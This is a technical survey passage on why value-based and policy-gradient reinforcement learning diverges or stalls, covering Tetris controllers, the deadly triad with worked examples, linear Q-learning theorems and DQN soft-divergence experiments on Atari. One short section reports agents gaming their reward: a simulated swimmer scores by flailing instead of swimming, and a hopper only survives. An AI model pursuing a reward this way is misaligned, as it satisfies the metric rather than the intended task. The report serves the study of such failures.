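It is less clear that oscillation made the Tetris players decline. Bertsekas (2011) had suggested a possible connection in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, and Wagner tested it with the standard features. Greedy updates produced the familiar decline, and a suitable amount of softening prevented it, which fits the overshooting account. One variant reached about 50,000 rows in two rounds but did not stay there. However, the oscillations were mostly temporary, and gradient methods with ordinary steps also stalled. In all the methods,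 the equations for the weights became so badly conditioned that tiny errors in the data could cause enormous errors in the solution. Wagner therefore suspected numerical instability more than oscillation. This diagnosis remains tentative because the evidence is mainly that bad conditioning and poor scores appeared together.

### Searching for weights directly

*Learning Tetris using the noisy cross-entropy method* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2006) used no value estimates. The cross-entropy method draws many sets of weights at random, plays games with each, keeps the sets that score best, and centres the next draw on those. Added noise stops the search from narrowing too early. The weighted sum still ranks the placements but no longer has to predict a score, so doubling every weight would double its outputs without changing any move.

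This player averaged 348,895 rows, roughly 110 times the best result from 1996. Gabillon and colleagues say it used the same 22 features, and Wagner agrees, but the score table in Algorta and Şimşek (2019), *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, lists a different set. The comparison doesn't depend on that entry, because *TD Pathologies* (2010) reports 600,000 to 900,000 rows for random search with the 22 features, compared with a few thousand for methods that estimate values.

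Scores from different papers are still hard to compare. Pierre Dellacherie built a controller with six features and set its weights by hand. Algorta and Şimşek report a score of 660,000 rows for it under strict rules for ending the game, while Gabillon and colleagues report about five million. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* reports about 910,000 rows for its best controller on the original game, but researchers usually cite a score of 35 million for this line of work, which comes from a simplified version.

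Gabillon and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they ran the competing methods themselves on a board of half the usual height. They used the old features and a set of nine newer ones that includes Dellacherie's six. The last column shows results for a method they chose, classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI).

| Features | Policy iteration with approximate values | Cross-entropy search | CBMPI |
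|---|---|---|---|
| The 22 features, including the constant | 350 | 500 | About 500 |
| The nine newer ones | 400 | 3,000 | 4,300 |

With the old features, direct search outscores the method that estimates values by much less than the famous scores suggest. The newer features multiply direct search's score by six but barely help the other method. Adding five more features, which CBMPI also used for its value estimates, raised that method's score only to 800. The newer features are evidently good enough to identify the best of about 17 placements, which is what a player needs, but they are much worse at predicting how many rows the player will clear before the game ends. Gabillon and colleagues had conjectured that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their values.

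How a method searches also matters, because policy gradient methods adjust the policy too and did only moderately well. With the old features on the full board, *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) reports about 14,000 rows for one of the best policy gradient methods. That is several times the 1996 score but only a twenty-fifth of what Szita and Lőrincz achieved.

CBMPI is still a form of policy iteration, but its improvement step fits a separate set of weights to choose moves instead of relying on the value formula. It takes a large sample of boards, tries every placement on each, plays a few moves further, and uses a value estimate for the rest of the game. It then fits the weights to pick, as nearly as possible, the placements that turned out best. On the full board, CBMPI averaged 21 million rows over 100 training runs, about as many as cross-entropy search, with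 roughly a sixth of the simulated moves. Ordinary policy iteration with approximate values reached 2,500 rows at best. The best single policy from CBMPI averaged 51 million rows over 10,000 games, a record at the time.

Algorta and Şimşek point out that the sampled boards came from a controller that already played well. CBMPI also fits its policy weights with an evolutionary search, as the competing direct methods do. Even so, a weighted sum of nine features can clear millions of rows. The early programs therefore cleared only a few thousand because of what they approximated and how they used the approximation, not because the task was too hard.

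The record controller earns a high return, but nobody knows how close it is to optimal. Algorta and Şimşek judged that the best programs still fell far short of expert humans playing without time pressure. The controller's aim is also hard to infer from its weights. The weight on the number of holes is +2.03, which alone would favor holes, but other features that holes affect have negative weights, the largest being −9.48 on the number of rows that contain holes.

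The score also does not show which reward a player was trained with. Bertsekas and Ioffe trained some players with no reward for clearing rows, only penalties for losing and for letting the wall grow taller over the next 10 to 100 pieces. These players cleared slightly more rows than the ones trained to clear rows, with a best average of 3,554.

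## A two-state problem in which value learning diverges

The Tetris programs departed from the theory in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which departure caused the problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the deadly triad with a much smaller example, which John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. The example has two states, no randomness and only zero rewards, yet the value estimates can grow without limit.

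*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) works through a version in which the first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself forever. Each state has only one action, so there is no policy to improve, and the program only has to estimate each state's value. It has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for the first state and 2w for the second. Both true values are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right.

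The program adjusts w by the step size α, times the gap between target and estimate, times the amount by which the estimate changes when w rises by 1. In the first state that last factor is 1. The target is the reward of zero plus the discounted estimate for the second state, which is 2γw. The update is therefore

new w = w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

If γ is above one half, the bracket is greater than 1 and w moves away from zero. In lecture slides, Josiah Hanna starts the example at w = 10 with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The estimate for the first state is then 10 and its target is 19.8. The update raises the estimate by 0.98 but also raises the target by 1.94, so the gap widens. Each update in the first state multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates w is about 115,000.

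A smaller step size slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it, and neither do the shrinking steps of the tabular theorem. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, w still grows more than 700,000-fold in a million updates. These steps sum to infinity, which lets a table entry recover from any bad starting value but also lets w grow without bound here.

### Updating both states

So far the program has never updated the second state, where the estimate is too high and a correction would lower w. There the estimate is 2w, the target is 2γw, and the estimate changes by 2 when w changes by 1. The change in w is

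α × 2 × (2γw − 2w) = −4α(1 − γ)w

If the program updates both states equally often, the two changes add up to

α[(2γ − 1) − 4(1 − γ)]w = α(6γ − 5)w

apart from a term in α², which is negligible for small steps. So w grows if γ is above 5/6 and shrinks if γ is below it.

At γ = 0.99, an update in the first state raises w by 9.8%, while one in the second lowers it by 0.4%. The second change is small because the second state leads to itself, so its target is only 1% below its estimate. It takes 24 updates in the second state to undo one in the first.

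### Removing one part of the triad at a time

A table has separate entries for the two states, say 10 and 20. If the program updates only the first entry, it rises to 19.8 and stops, because changing the entry no longer changes its target. That value is wrong but bounded. If the program updates both entries, the second shrinks by 0.1% with each update and the first follows it to zero, regardless of how much of the data comes from each state.

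*Full returns* replace the bootstrapped target with the sum of the rewards that follow, which is zero. Each update in the first state then multiplies w by 0.9, so 100 updates shrink it from 10 to about 0.0003. The program can also bootstrap less by adding up the rewards for n steps before using an estimate. The target is then 2γⁿw, and w shrinks once γⁿ is below one half, which takes at least 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

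*On-policy data* contains each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it. In this task, an agent leaves the first state immediately and then stays in the second. So w rises to 10.98 and then falls towards zero by 0.4% per update.

This is easy to get wrong in practice. Suppose the programmer interrupts every run after ten updates in the second state and restarts the agent in the first. Each run multiplies w by about 1.05, so w diverges even though the policy under evaluation chose every action. The restarts change the distribution of the data, but the targets are still computed as if the task never ends.

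Kang sets out a general proof of convergence for on-policy data in two steps. The distance between two sets of estimates is their average squared difference, with each state weighted by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. First, following the policy for one step leaves these shares unchanged, so looking one step ahead cannot increase the distance, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Second, the program fits its weights to the new targets by least squares, using the same shares, which cannot increase the distance either. Together, the two steps are a contraction, like the Bellman operation on a table.

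The first step fails with other data. If each state supplies half the data, the average squared estimate is 2.5w². But both states lead to the second state, where the squared estimate is 4w², so looking ahead makes the estimates larger on average. The best fit to the new targets is 1.2γw, which is larger than w exactly when γ is above 5/6.

On-policy convergence is a weaker result than it may seem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) bounds the final error at 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best possible fit, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but a program searching for a better policy has to change it.

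### Baird's star

The better-known example is a six-state problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995. Five outer states all lead to the sixth, which leads to itself, and again every reward is zero. Each state's estimate combines its own weight with one weight that all six share. Rawat explains the divergence by counting the updates that raise and lower the shared weight. When the estimate for the sixth state is large, each of the five outer states has a target above its estimate, so updating any of them raises the shared weight. Only updating the sixth state lowers it. If the program updates all six equally often, there are five increases for every decrease, and the decrease is small when γ is close to 1.

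Value learning can diverge even without the two-state problem's crude formula, in which a single weight forces the second estimate to be twice the first. Baird's program has seven weights for six states, so it can represent any set of values, and it updates every state, yet it still diverges. Baird also gave a version with two actions per state in which Q-learning diverges.

Extra parameters can still help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learned number u to the two-state problem, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and updated both states equally often. The values rose sharply, then returned to zero. As w grows, u rises faster and faster, reducing the ratio between the estimates from 2 towards 1. Once the estimates are nearly equal, both targets are below them. Experiments, such as those on Atari games, are needed to test whether the many parameters of a deep network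 have a similar effect.

### Repairs and what they cost

The ordinary update treats the target as fixed, although the target also depends on w. Baird's *residual gradient* method accounts for this dependence and moves w in the direction that reduces the squared gap between estimate and target. In the first state the gap is (2γ − 1)w, so w changes by −α(2γ − 1)²w and shrinks by 9.6% per update.

The method can be very slow. In the second state, it lowers w by only 0.004% per update, while the ordinary method lowers it by 0.4%. It also gives wrong answers when transitions are random, unless the program can draw two independent next states from the same starting point. Suppose a state S leads with equal probability to X, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the run, or to Y, which gives a reward of 2 and ends it. Without discounting, the true values of S, X and Y are 1, 0 and 2. With one sample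 at a time, the program can reduce the average squared gap at S by moving the values of X and Y closer together, and it settles on ½ and 1½ for them, even when each state has its own table entry. A simulator can supply the second sample, but a record of past experience usually can't.

*Gradient temporal-difference* methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2009, avoid the second sample by learning a second set of weights. These keep a running estimate of the average gap, which the program uses to change the main weights. If the program updates only the first state of the two-state problem, the extra weight settles near (2γ − 1)w, and w then shrinks just as it does with residual gradients. Rawat notes that the methods converge off-policy when the value estimates are weighted sums of features, but that they need twice as many parameters and a second step size to tune. Van Hasselt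 and colleagues observed in 2018 that fixes of this kind had mostly not been extended to neural networks and that few practitioners used them.

Practitioners more often compute the targets with a *target network*, a frozen copy of the weights that is refreshed periodically. Between refreshes the targets are fixed, so learning is ordinary regression. But if the program updates only the first state, w approaches 2γ times its frozen value, and each refresh nearly doubles it. If the program updates both states equally, the factor is 1.2γ, or 1.188. Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that a target network slows the divergence in this example but does not prevent it.

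A target network can do better when there is more than one weight. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that repeated fitting to frozen targets converges from any starting weights if its spectral radius, which measures long-run growth per round, is below 1. In the two-state problem with equal updates, the spectral radius is 1.2γ, so the condition fails when γ is above the same threshold of 5/6.

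*Truncation* caps the estimates used in the targets at the largest possible return. Chen and Maguluri report that a target network with truncation makes Q-learning with weighted sums provably stable, up to an approximation error. That error can be large. If the programmer knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the cap at γ = 0.99 is 100. With equal updates, w then grows until both targets reach 99 and stops at 59.4, the best fit to them, although the correct value is zero.

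### Exploration that keeps the weights bounded

Linear Q-learning replaces the table with a weighted sum of features. According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers largely believed for decades that it could diverge. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008), Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro proved that linear Q-learning converges when a fixed policy gathers the data, under a condition on how closely that policy resembles the greedy ones. They added that the condition "will seldom be met in practice".

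*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives a small example that can be used to calculate how much exploration causes divergence. There is one state with two actions, whose estimated values are θ/2 and θ, where θ is the only weight. Suppose first that all rewards are zero. If θ is positive, the second action is greedy and the target for both actions is γθ. At γ = 0.99, taking the greedy action lowers θ by 0.01αθ, where α is the step size. Taking the other action raises θ by 0.245αθ, because that action's estimate is far below the target. So θ grows if more than about 4% of the choices are non-greedy. With ε = 0.1, an epsilon-greedy program makes a non-greedy choice 5% of the time, and at a step size of 0.1 its weight doubles about every 2,700 updates.

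Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that a different way of exploring keeps the weights of linear Q-learning bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, added a rate. Their program picks an action at random with probability ε. Otherwise it uses a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(κ × the action's estimate)

The adaptive temperature κ is a constant κ₀ divided by the length of the weight vector, or κ₀ if that length is below 1. Once the length is at least 1, κ falls as the weights grow, so multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In the one-state example with ε = 0.05 and κ₀ = 10, 3.1% of choices are non-greedy whatever the size of θ, and θ shrinks.

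An epsilon-greedy program that explored just as rarely would also be safe in this example. The proof requires the softmax rule and the temperature because they prevent small changes in the weights from causing abrupt changes in behaviour.

Liu and colleagues assume that an agent acting at random can get from any state to any other and does not visit them in a fixed cycle. They also require a small enough ε, a large enough κ₀ and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Under these conditions, the effect of the starting weights on the average squared length of the weight vector fades, and the rest stays below a constant. The algorithm is unchanged, with no target network, truncation or store of old data.

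All of this is consistent with the counterexamples. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example and Baird's star both fix in advance how often the program updates each state, regardless of how the agent would move. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the data come from an agent that moves through the task and nearly always takes the greedy action, so they are close to on-policy for the greedy policy that the targets assume.

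The theorem does not cover the two-state problem, because nothing leads back to the first state. If the second state returned to the first instead of looping, the agent would again spend half its time in each state, but these equal proportions would be harmless because the task itself would produce them. The target in the second state would be γw, less than half the estimate of 2w, and the two changes would add up to α(4γ − 5)w, which is always a decrease.

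So the old belief was too broad, but value learning can still diverge when a program explores more or learns from a fixed log. In Kang's version of the two-state problem, 99% of the data in the log come from the first state, and w grows almost as fast as it would with no data from the second.

Weights can also stay bounded without converging. Wagner's program at the two junctions kept its estimates between 0.03 and 0.90 while it switched policies forever. Liu and colleagues prove in the same paper that tabular Q-learning with softmax exploration converges to the optimal values, but for linear Q-learning they prove only the bound. The size of the bound depends on γ, the number of states and actions, and the largest reward and feature. It does not measure the distance from the optimum.

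Weights that converge can still produce a bad policy. Suppose the first action in the one-state example gives a reward of 1 and the second gives ½, with ε = 0.05 and κ₀ = 10 as before. The true values are 100 and 99.5. The average update is zero when θ is about 250, so the estimates settle around 125 and 250, though no return can exceed 100. The greedy policy therefore chooses the second action and gets half the best possible return.

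If we swap the rewards and go back to epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, θ grows until the numbers overflow, but the greedy action is the better one up to that point.

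## Deep Q-networks on Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where it beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. Two years later the team reported results comparable to those of a professional games tester across 49 games, using the same network design and hyperparameters throughout. DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, so its values could grow without limit, as they do in the two-state problem.

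### From the screen to an updated network

DQN shrinks each screen image, converts it to greyscale and stacks it with other recent ones. The stacking is needed because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so if the state were one image, what happens next would depend on more than the current state. The first layers of the network apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. The last layer has one output for each joystick action, so a single pass gives all the Q-values for a state. DQN repeats each chosen action for four frames, so it makes about 15 decisions per second of play.

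Training repeats a short cycle. The numbers here are the settings of van Hasselt and colleagues.

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, or a random one in 1% of cases. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay memory that holds the last million steps.
2. After every fourth step, the program draws 32 stored steps at random.
3. For each of them it computes the usual Q-learning target, taking the estimates for the next state from the target network, a frozen copy of the weights. If the game ended, the target is the reward alone.
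4. The program adjusts the current weights to bring its estimates closer to the targets.
5. Every 2,500 steps it copies the current weights into the target network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10,000 steps as an example.

Successive screens are nearly identical. A network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting its shared weights to the current situation and could spoil its estimates for others. Random draws from the replay memory mix many situations, and each stored step is drawn about eight times before it is discarded. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance deteriorated severely without replay. But the stored steps come from many earlier versions of the policy, so replay also makes the data more off-policy.

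The target network keeps the targets fixed for the 625 updates between one copy of the weights and the next. In the two-state problem, this slowed the divergence but did not prevent it.

### Fifty-seven thousand runs

In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the value estimates of such agents go wrong. They varied the formula for the target (four versions), the number of rewards in it before bootstrapping (one, three or ten), the size of the network (four sizes) and the way replay favours steps with large errors (seven versions). They ran each of the 336 combinations on 57 games with three random seeds, for a total of 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, or nearly four days of play at normal speed. This was too short to reach the best scores of the time but long enough to see how the values behaved.

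The program clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. With γ at 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so any estimate above 100 must be wrong. The study calls such estimates soft divergence.

Clipping the rewards also changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points and a ghost worth 200 both count as 1, so an optimal policy for the clipped rewards may not get the highest score in the game.

No run became unbounded, meaning that no estimate overflowed the computer's number format. Soft divergence was common, though, and it depended heavily on the formula for the target. All four versions of the formula pick an action for the next state and then use an estimate of that action's value. They differ in which network, the current or the frozen one, picks the action and which estimates its value.

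| Method | Picks the action | Values the action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Frozen | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Frozen | Frozen | Among the two lowest |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Frozen | About 10% |

Training without a target network does not always cause divergence. Plain Q-learning has no target network, and 39% of its runs never produced an impossible value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore overstates the problem when it claims that, without a target network, prediction and target shift together, "causing divergence".

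### Why the highest estimate is too high

Plain Q-learning overestimates values even when its errors average zero. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, the higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Bootstrapping compounds this overestimate. If every target contains it and the discount factor is 0.99, the values settle 49.5 above the true values (0.99 × 0.5/0.01).

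Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. If the errors of the two sets were independent, the second set would not tend to overestimate an action just because the first did, and the value in this example would be right on average. In DQN, the frozen network is an older version of the current one, so their errors are related and the correction is only partial.

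Inverse double Q-learning reduces the overestimate but does not use frozen target values, so it separates the two effects. It had roughly half as many soft divergences as plain Q-learning. Target Q-learning was more stable than inverse double Q-learning, even though it still takes the maximum of a single set of estimates. Freezing the values therefore seems to have helped more than correcting the overestimate.

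### Longer targets, larger networks and uneven replay

The number of rewards before bootstrapping had the largest effect. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs diverged softly when the target contained one reward, but only 21% did when it contained ten. Overestimates compound less with ten rewards because the target bootstraps only once every ten steps. If each bootstrapped value is 0.5 too high, the estimates rise by 4.7 with ten rewards and by 49.5 with one.

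A drawback of longer targets is that the ten rewards come from the policy in use at the time, including its mistakes, while Q-learning is meant to estimate the value of playing well from the next step on.

Prioritised replay is usually used to make the program learn more from surprising events. It draws a stored step with a probability proportional to its error raised to a power. At the highest power in the study, 2, a step with ten times the error comes up a hundred times as often. Prioritising can leave some states with too few corrections, as in the two-state problem. As prioritisation became stronger, soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% of runs with plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. Giving smaller updates to the steps that come up too often partly offset the harm.

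With plain Q-learning, Van Hasselt and colleagues found soft divergence in 53% of runs for small networks and 67% for larger ones. They had expected larger networks to be more stable, since a network with enough freedom might behave more like a table. With Double Q-learning, soft divergence occurred in about 10% of runs for all network sizes. The larger networks still played better.

### Impossible values and good play

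Many estimates grew quickly to more than a million and then came back below 100. The same rise and fall had appeared in the two-state problem once its formula had a second learned parameter. However, larger networks did not diverge less often, which is evidence against extra parameters being the reason the Atari estimates recovered. The two-state problem shows that such a recovery is possible, but its cause in the Atari runs remains unclear.

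The best single configuration also doesn't fit a simple account, because it combined the large network, uniform replay and ten-step returns with *plain* Q-learning targets, the least stable of the four kinds. Ten-step returns, however, leave plain Q-learning with much less overestimation to correct. A target network also slows learning, because changes in the current estimates don't affect the targets until the next copy. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024), Gallici, Fellows and colleagues give this delay as a reason not to use a target network. In runs of only 20 million frames, speed may have mattered more than a further gain in stability.

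An agent can also play well with inaccurate values, because a greedy policy depends only on how the actions are ranked. Adding 900 to every estimate would not change any decision. In some plain Q-learning runs, the values were around 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well, from which van Hasselt and colleagues infer that the ranking was still roughly right. The outputs for one screen share every layer except the last, so an error may well inflate them together.

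Small errors can reverse the ranking, though. With γ at 0.99, collecting the same rewards one decision later might lower a return from 50 to 49.5. If the estimates are near 1,000, an error that differs between the two actions by 0.05% can reverse their order. Across the whole study, runs with soft divergence tended to score poorly. Many of the runs that had both problems used one-step targets, so the correlation does not clearly show that the false values caused the poor scores.

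The usual scale puts random play at 0% and a professional tester at 100%. The best configuration matched or beat the tester in 21 of the 57 games. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because they come from the best stretch of each run. The agent reached 522% in Boxing and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long sequence of moves before earning any points. An agent that moves at random 1% of the time rarely completes such a sequence, and tabular Q-learning would fail there for the same reason within any practical number of steps. In Boxing the agent has a high-return policy, but the 522% score doesn't show how far that policy is from the optimum.

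### When a deep update is a contraction

Achiam and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked when a deep Q-learning update brings all estimates closer to Q*, as the Bellman operation does for a table. If the step size α is small, one average update changes the estimate for a state-action pair i by approximately

α Σ K(i, j) ρ(j) [target(j) − Q(j)]

The sum runs over all pairs j, where ρ(j) is the share of the replay data that comes from j, and K(i, j) measures how strongly an update at j moves the estimate at i. In a table, K(i, j) is zero unless i and j are the same pair. Each part of the triad enters through a different factor: function approximation through K, off-policy data through ρ, and bootstrapping through the target.

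Their theorem holds K and ρ fixed, as for a weighted sum of features with an unchanging data distribution. The update is a contraction if α is small enough not to overshoot, every pair occurs in the data, and every pair i satisfies

Σ |K(i, j)| ρ(j) < [(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)] K(i, i) ρ(i)

where the sum now leaves out i itself. At γ = 0.99 the fraction in square brackets is 1/199. The updates at all other pairs together may therefore influence an estimate only 1/199 as strongly as updates at the pair itself. A network that met the condition would barely carry over anything from one state to another, and that was the reason for using a network.

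Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and doubt that such an analysis can explain why value learning with weighted sums usually works. The condition guarantees stability where it holds, but its failure doesn't imply divergence. Its main use is to show how an error can grow through repeated updates. Suppose the data contain no example of some action in a state. Updates elsewhere can still raise that action's estimated value through the shared weights, and the higher estimate raises the target for any state-action pair that leads to that state. Updating those pairs then raises the action's estimate again, and the data contain no observation to correct it.

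The overshooting condition may explain why larger networks diverged more often in van Hasselt and colleagues' 2018 experiments. They used the same step size for all four network sizes, and a given step size can change the estimates more when more weights move at once. Because they didn't test other step sizes, their results can't confirm this explanation.

Achiam and colleagues also built an algorithm that cancels much of the spillover within each batch of data. It learned simulated robot tasks stably without a target network, but it required a lot of computation.

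### Normalisation in place of a target network

Layer normalisation is a remedy that needs less computation. For each input, it subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides the results by their standard deviation, which fixes the length of the output vector. If that length is at most 1 and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs, no estimate can exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) points out that this limit also applies to actions missing from the data, whose estimates could otherwise grow unchecked.

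A simplified version of the idea works on the two-state problem. The two states have features 1 and 2, so their estimates are w and 2w. Dividing each feature by its own size makes both features 1 and both estimates w. The target in the first state is then γw instead of 2γw, so every update shrinks w, even if the program never updates the second state.

Normalising the sizes of the features does not remove all instability, because a network has many features and their proportions can still differ between a state and its successor. Gallici and colleagues split the instability into a part due to the network's nonlinearity and a part due to off-policy data. With layer normalisation, the nonlinear part disappears as the network becomes wider. The off-policy part remains, but if the activation function has a slope of at most 1, this part is at most (γ/2)², or 0.245 at γ = 0.99, for any data distribution.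 A penalty that pulls the last layer's weights towards zero slightly more strongly than this offsets the off-policy part.

Their theorem then guarantees that the weights converge without a target network or replay memory, even off-policy. It assumes that the weights are confined to a bounded region, the data come from a fixed distribution, and the step sizes meet the same two conditions as in tabular Q-learning. The network must also be wider than some unspecified finite width. As stated, the theorem applies to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas in Q-learning the greedy policy changes with the weights.

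The weights converge to a point where the average update is zero, but Gallici and colleagues stress that the values there may be wrong. The penalty alone can make them very wrong. For example, with a single state, a reward of 1 at every step and one normalised feature equal to 1, the true value is 100, but the weight settles where 1 + 0.99w − w − 0.245w = 0, at about 3.9. This example would have been stable without any penalty.

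Gallici and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty sparingly. They needed a little of it for Baird's star, where layer normalisation did most to prevent divergence, and none in their other experiments. Because their Atari agents trained without the penalty that the theorem requires, the agents' success supports the idea behind the theorem more than its guarantee.

The PQN algorithm plays many copies of a game at once, updates on the fresh data and blends targets of different lengths. It reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 games after up to 400 million frames, 20 times as many as in the 2018 runs. It fell short mainly in games that are hard to explore. In a test on ten games, layer normalisation improved its scores markedly. Adding back a replay memory of a million steps did not change final performance and made training take about six times as long. Replay had been critical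 to DQN because it supplied varied data, but parallel games can evidently supply that variety too.

Normalisation seems to matter less when the data are on-policy. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that normalisation still helped in most environments but was less critical than in off-policy methods, because the targets are more stable. This fits an explanation based on the deadly triad.

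### Newer guarantees for networks and frozen targets

In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove convergence for two-layer networks whose features change during training. They assume infinitely many hidden units and let the weights follow the average update continuously, instead of in separate steps based on samples. They also add random noise to the weights and pull them towards zero. If the target were frozen, the noise and the pull would make the weights settle into a single best fit. With a moving target, the weights still converge if they settle faster than the target can shift that best fit.

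The result also covers off-policy soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth function, when the data come from a fixed distribution. But the noise and the pull also bias the final values. Settai and colleagues give an explicit sufficient condition that requires the pull to grow roughly with the square of the range of values the network can represent, so large returns make the bias harder to avoid. They offer no guarantee for networks of finite width or for learning from samples.

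They also ran finite networks on simplified versions of two Atari games, with a fixed policy in each. In Asterix, the error under ordinary learning fell and then grew, and the pull towards zero suppressed most of that growth. In Breakout, ordinary learning was already stable. The noise added little in either game. They didn't measure whether either game met the condition in their theorem.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* examines how often to refresh the target network when Q-values are weighted sums of features. If repeated fitting to frozen targets passes a stability test that allows for changes in the greedy policy, Q-learning with a suitable constant step size converges for every sufficiently long interval between refreshes. It converges to the exact solution of the Bellman equation as fitted with those features, without added penalties or caps. Shorter intervals may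 or may not work. The main proof leaves out sampling noise and does not extend to networks that learn their own features.

Two works from August 2026 describe DQN very differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "not only convergent" but also successful on large problems, citing a 2023 proof that gives sufficient conditions for a version of DQN to converge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, call its training "notoriously unstable". They attribute the instability to biased targets, greedy choices that are sensitive to small errors, and heavy reuse of stored data. The two descriptions are compatible if "convergent" refers only to a DQN that meets the proof's conditions.

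## Policy gradients that stall or settle on a poor policy

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained four algorithms on simulated robots, including a swimmer in a water-like fluid. They found that the swimmer could earn a respectable return of about 130 by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. The learning curve for such a run rises and levels off, as it would if the robot had learned to swim, so the difference is visible only in a video.

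Comparing scores would not have helped much. Three of the four algorithms averaged 31, 50 and 107 over five runs each, all lower than a flailing robot scores. The fourth averaged 214, so at least one of its runs found a policy that scores higher than flailing.

The same study includes a one-legged hopper that earns a bonus for every step it survives, up to a thousand steps. One algorithm learned only to survive until the end and got a return of about 1,000, while the best algorithm averaged 2,965.

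### The policy gradient

Henderson and colleagues class all four algorithms as policy gradient methods. The direction in which such a method moves the policy's parameters is

∇V = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

V is the expected return from the starting states, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that increases the action's probability fastest. The average is over the states the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. Programs usually replace Q(s, a) with the advantage A(s, a), which is Q(s, a) minus the policy's average value in that state. This leaves the gradient unchanged and makes it easier to see that actions become more probable when they do better than the policy's usual behaviour.

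Two of the four algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), are now standard. TRPO limits how far one update may move the action probabilities, measured by the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO replaces that limit with a penalty on the divergence or with clipping, which removes the gain from moving a probability too far in one update.

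### A car that learns to stand still

*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) studies a task in which the early rewards lead away from the solution. A car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up to a flag, so it has to gain momentum from the opposite hill. Reaching the flag earns 100 points. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the acceleration, which is at most 1, and a run lasts at most a thousand steps. Any run that reaches the flag in time therefore ends with a positive score, while standing still scores zero. But until the car first reaches the flag, the agent can learn from the data only that accelerating less gives a higher score.

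Colas and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm also used for the surviving hopper. It outputs a single action for each state and adds noise for exploration. With noise on the actions, the car reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22% of 1,000 trials, compared with 42% with noise on the network's weights. A search that ignored the reward and tried varied behaviour always reached the flag, after fewer than 4,000 steps on average and often while its policies were still random. DDPG did worse because it learned from the rewards it had received.

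### What the theorems prove for a table

Suppose a program stores a number θ(s, a) in a table for every state-action pair and uses a softmax policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp θ(s, a). The expected return is not a concave function of these numbers, so the usual guarantee against gradient ascent getting stuck at a local optimum does not apply. But Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that with exact gradients the values converge to the optimum in every state.

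The theorem requires training runs to have a positive probability of starting in each state. It also requires a small constant step size. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the upper limit as (1 − γ)³/8, which is one eight-millionth at γ = 0.99.

For a softmax table, the gradient for a single entry is

d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

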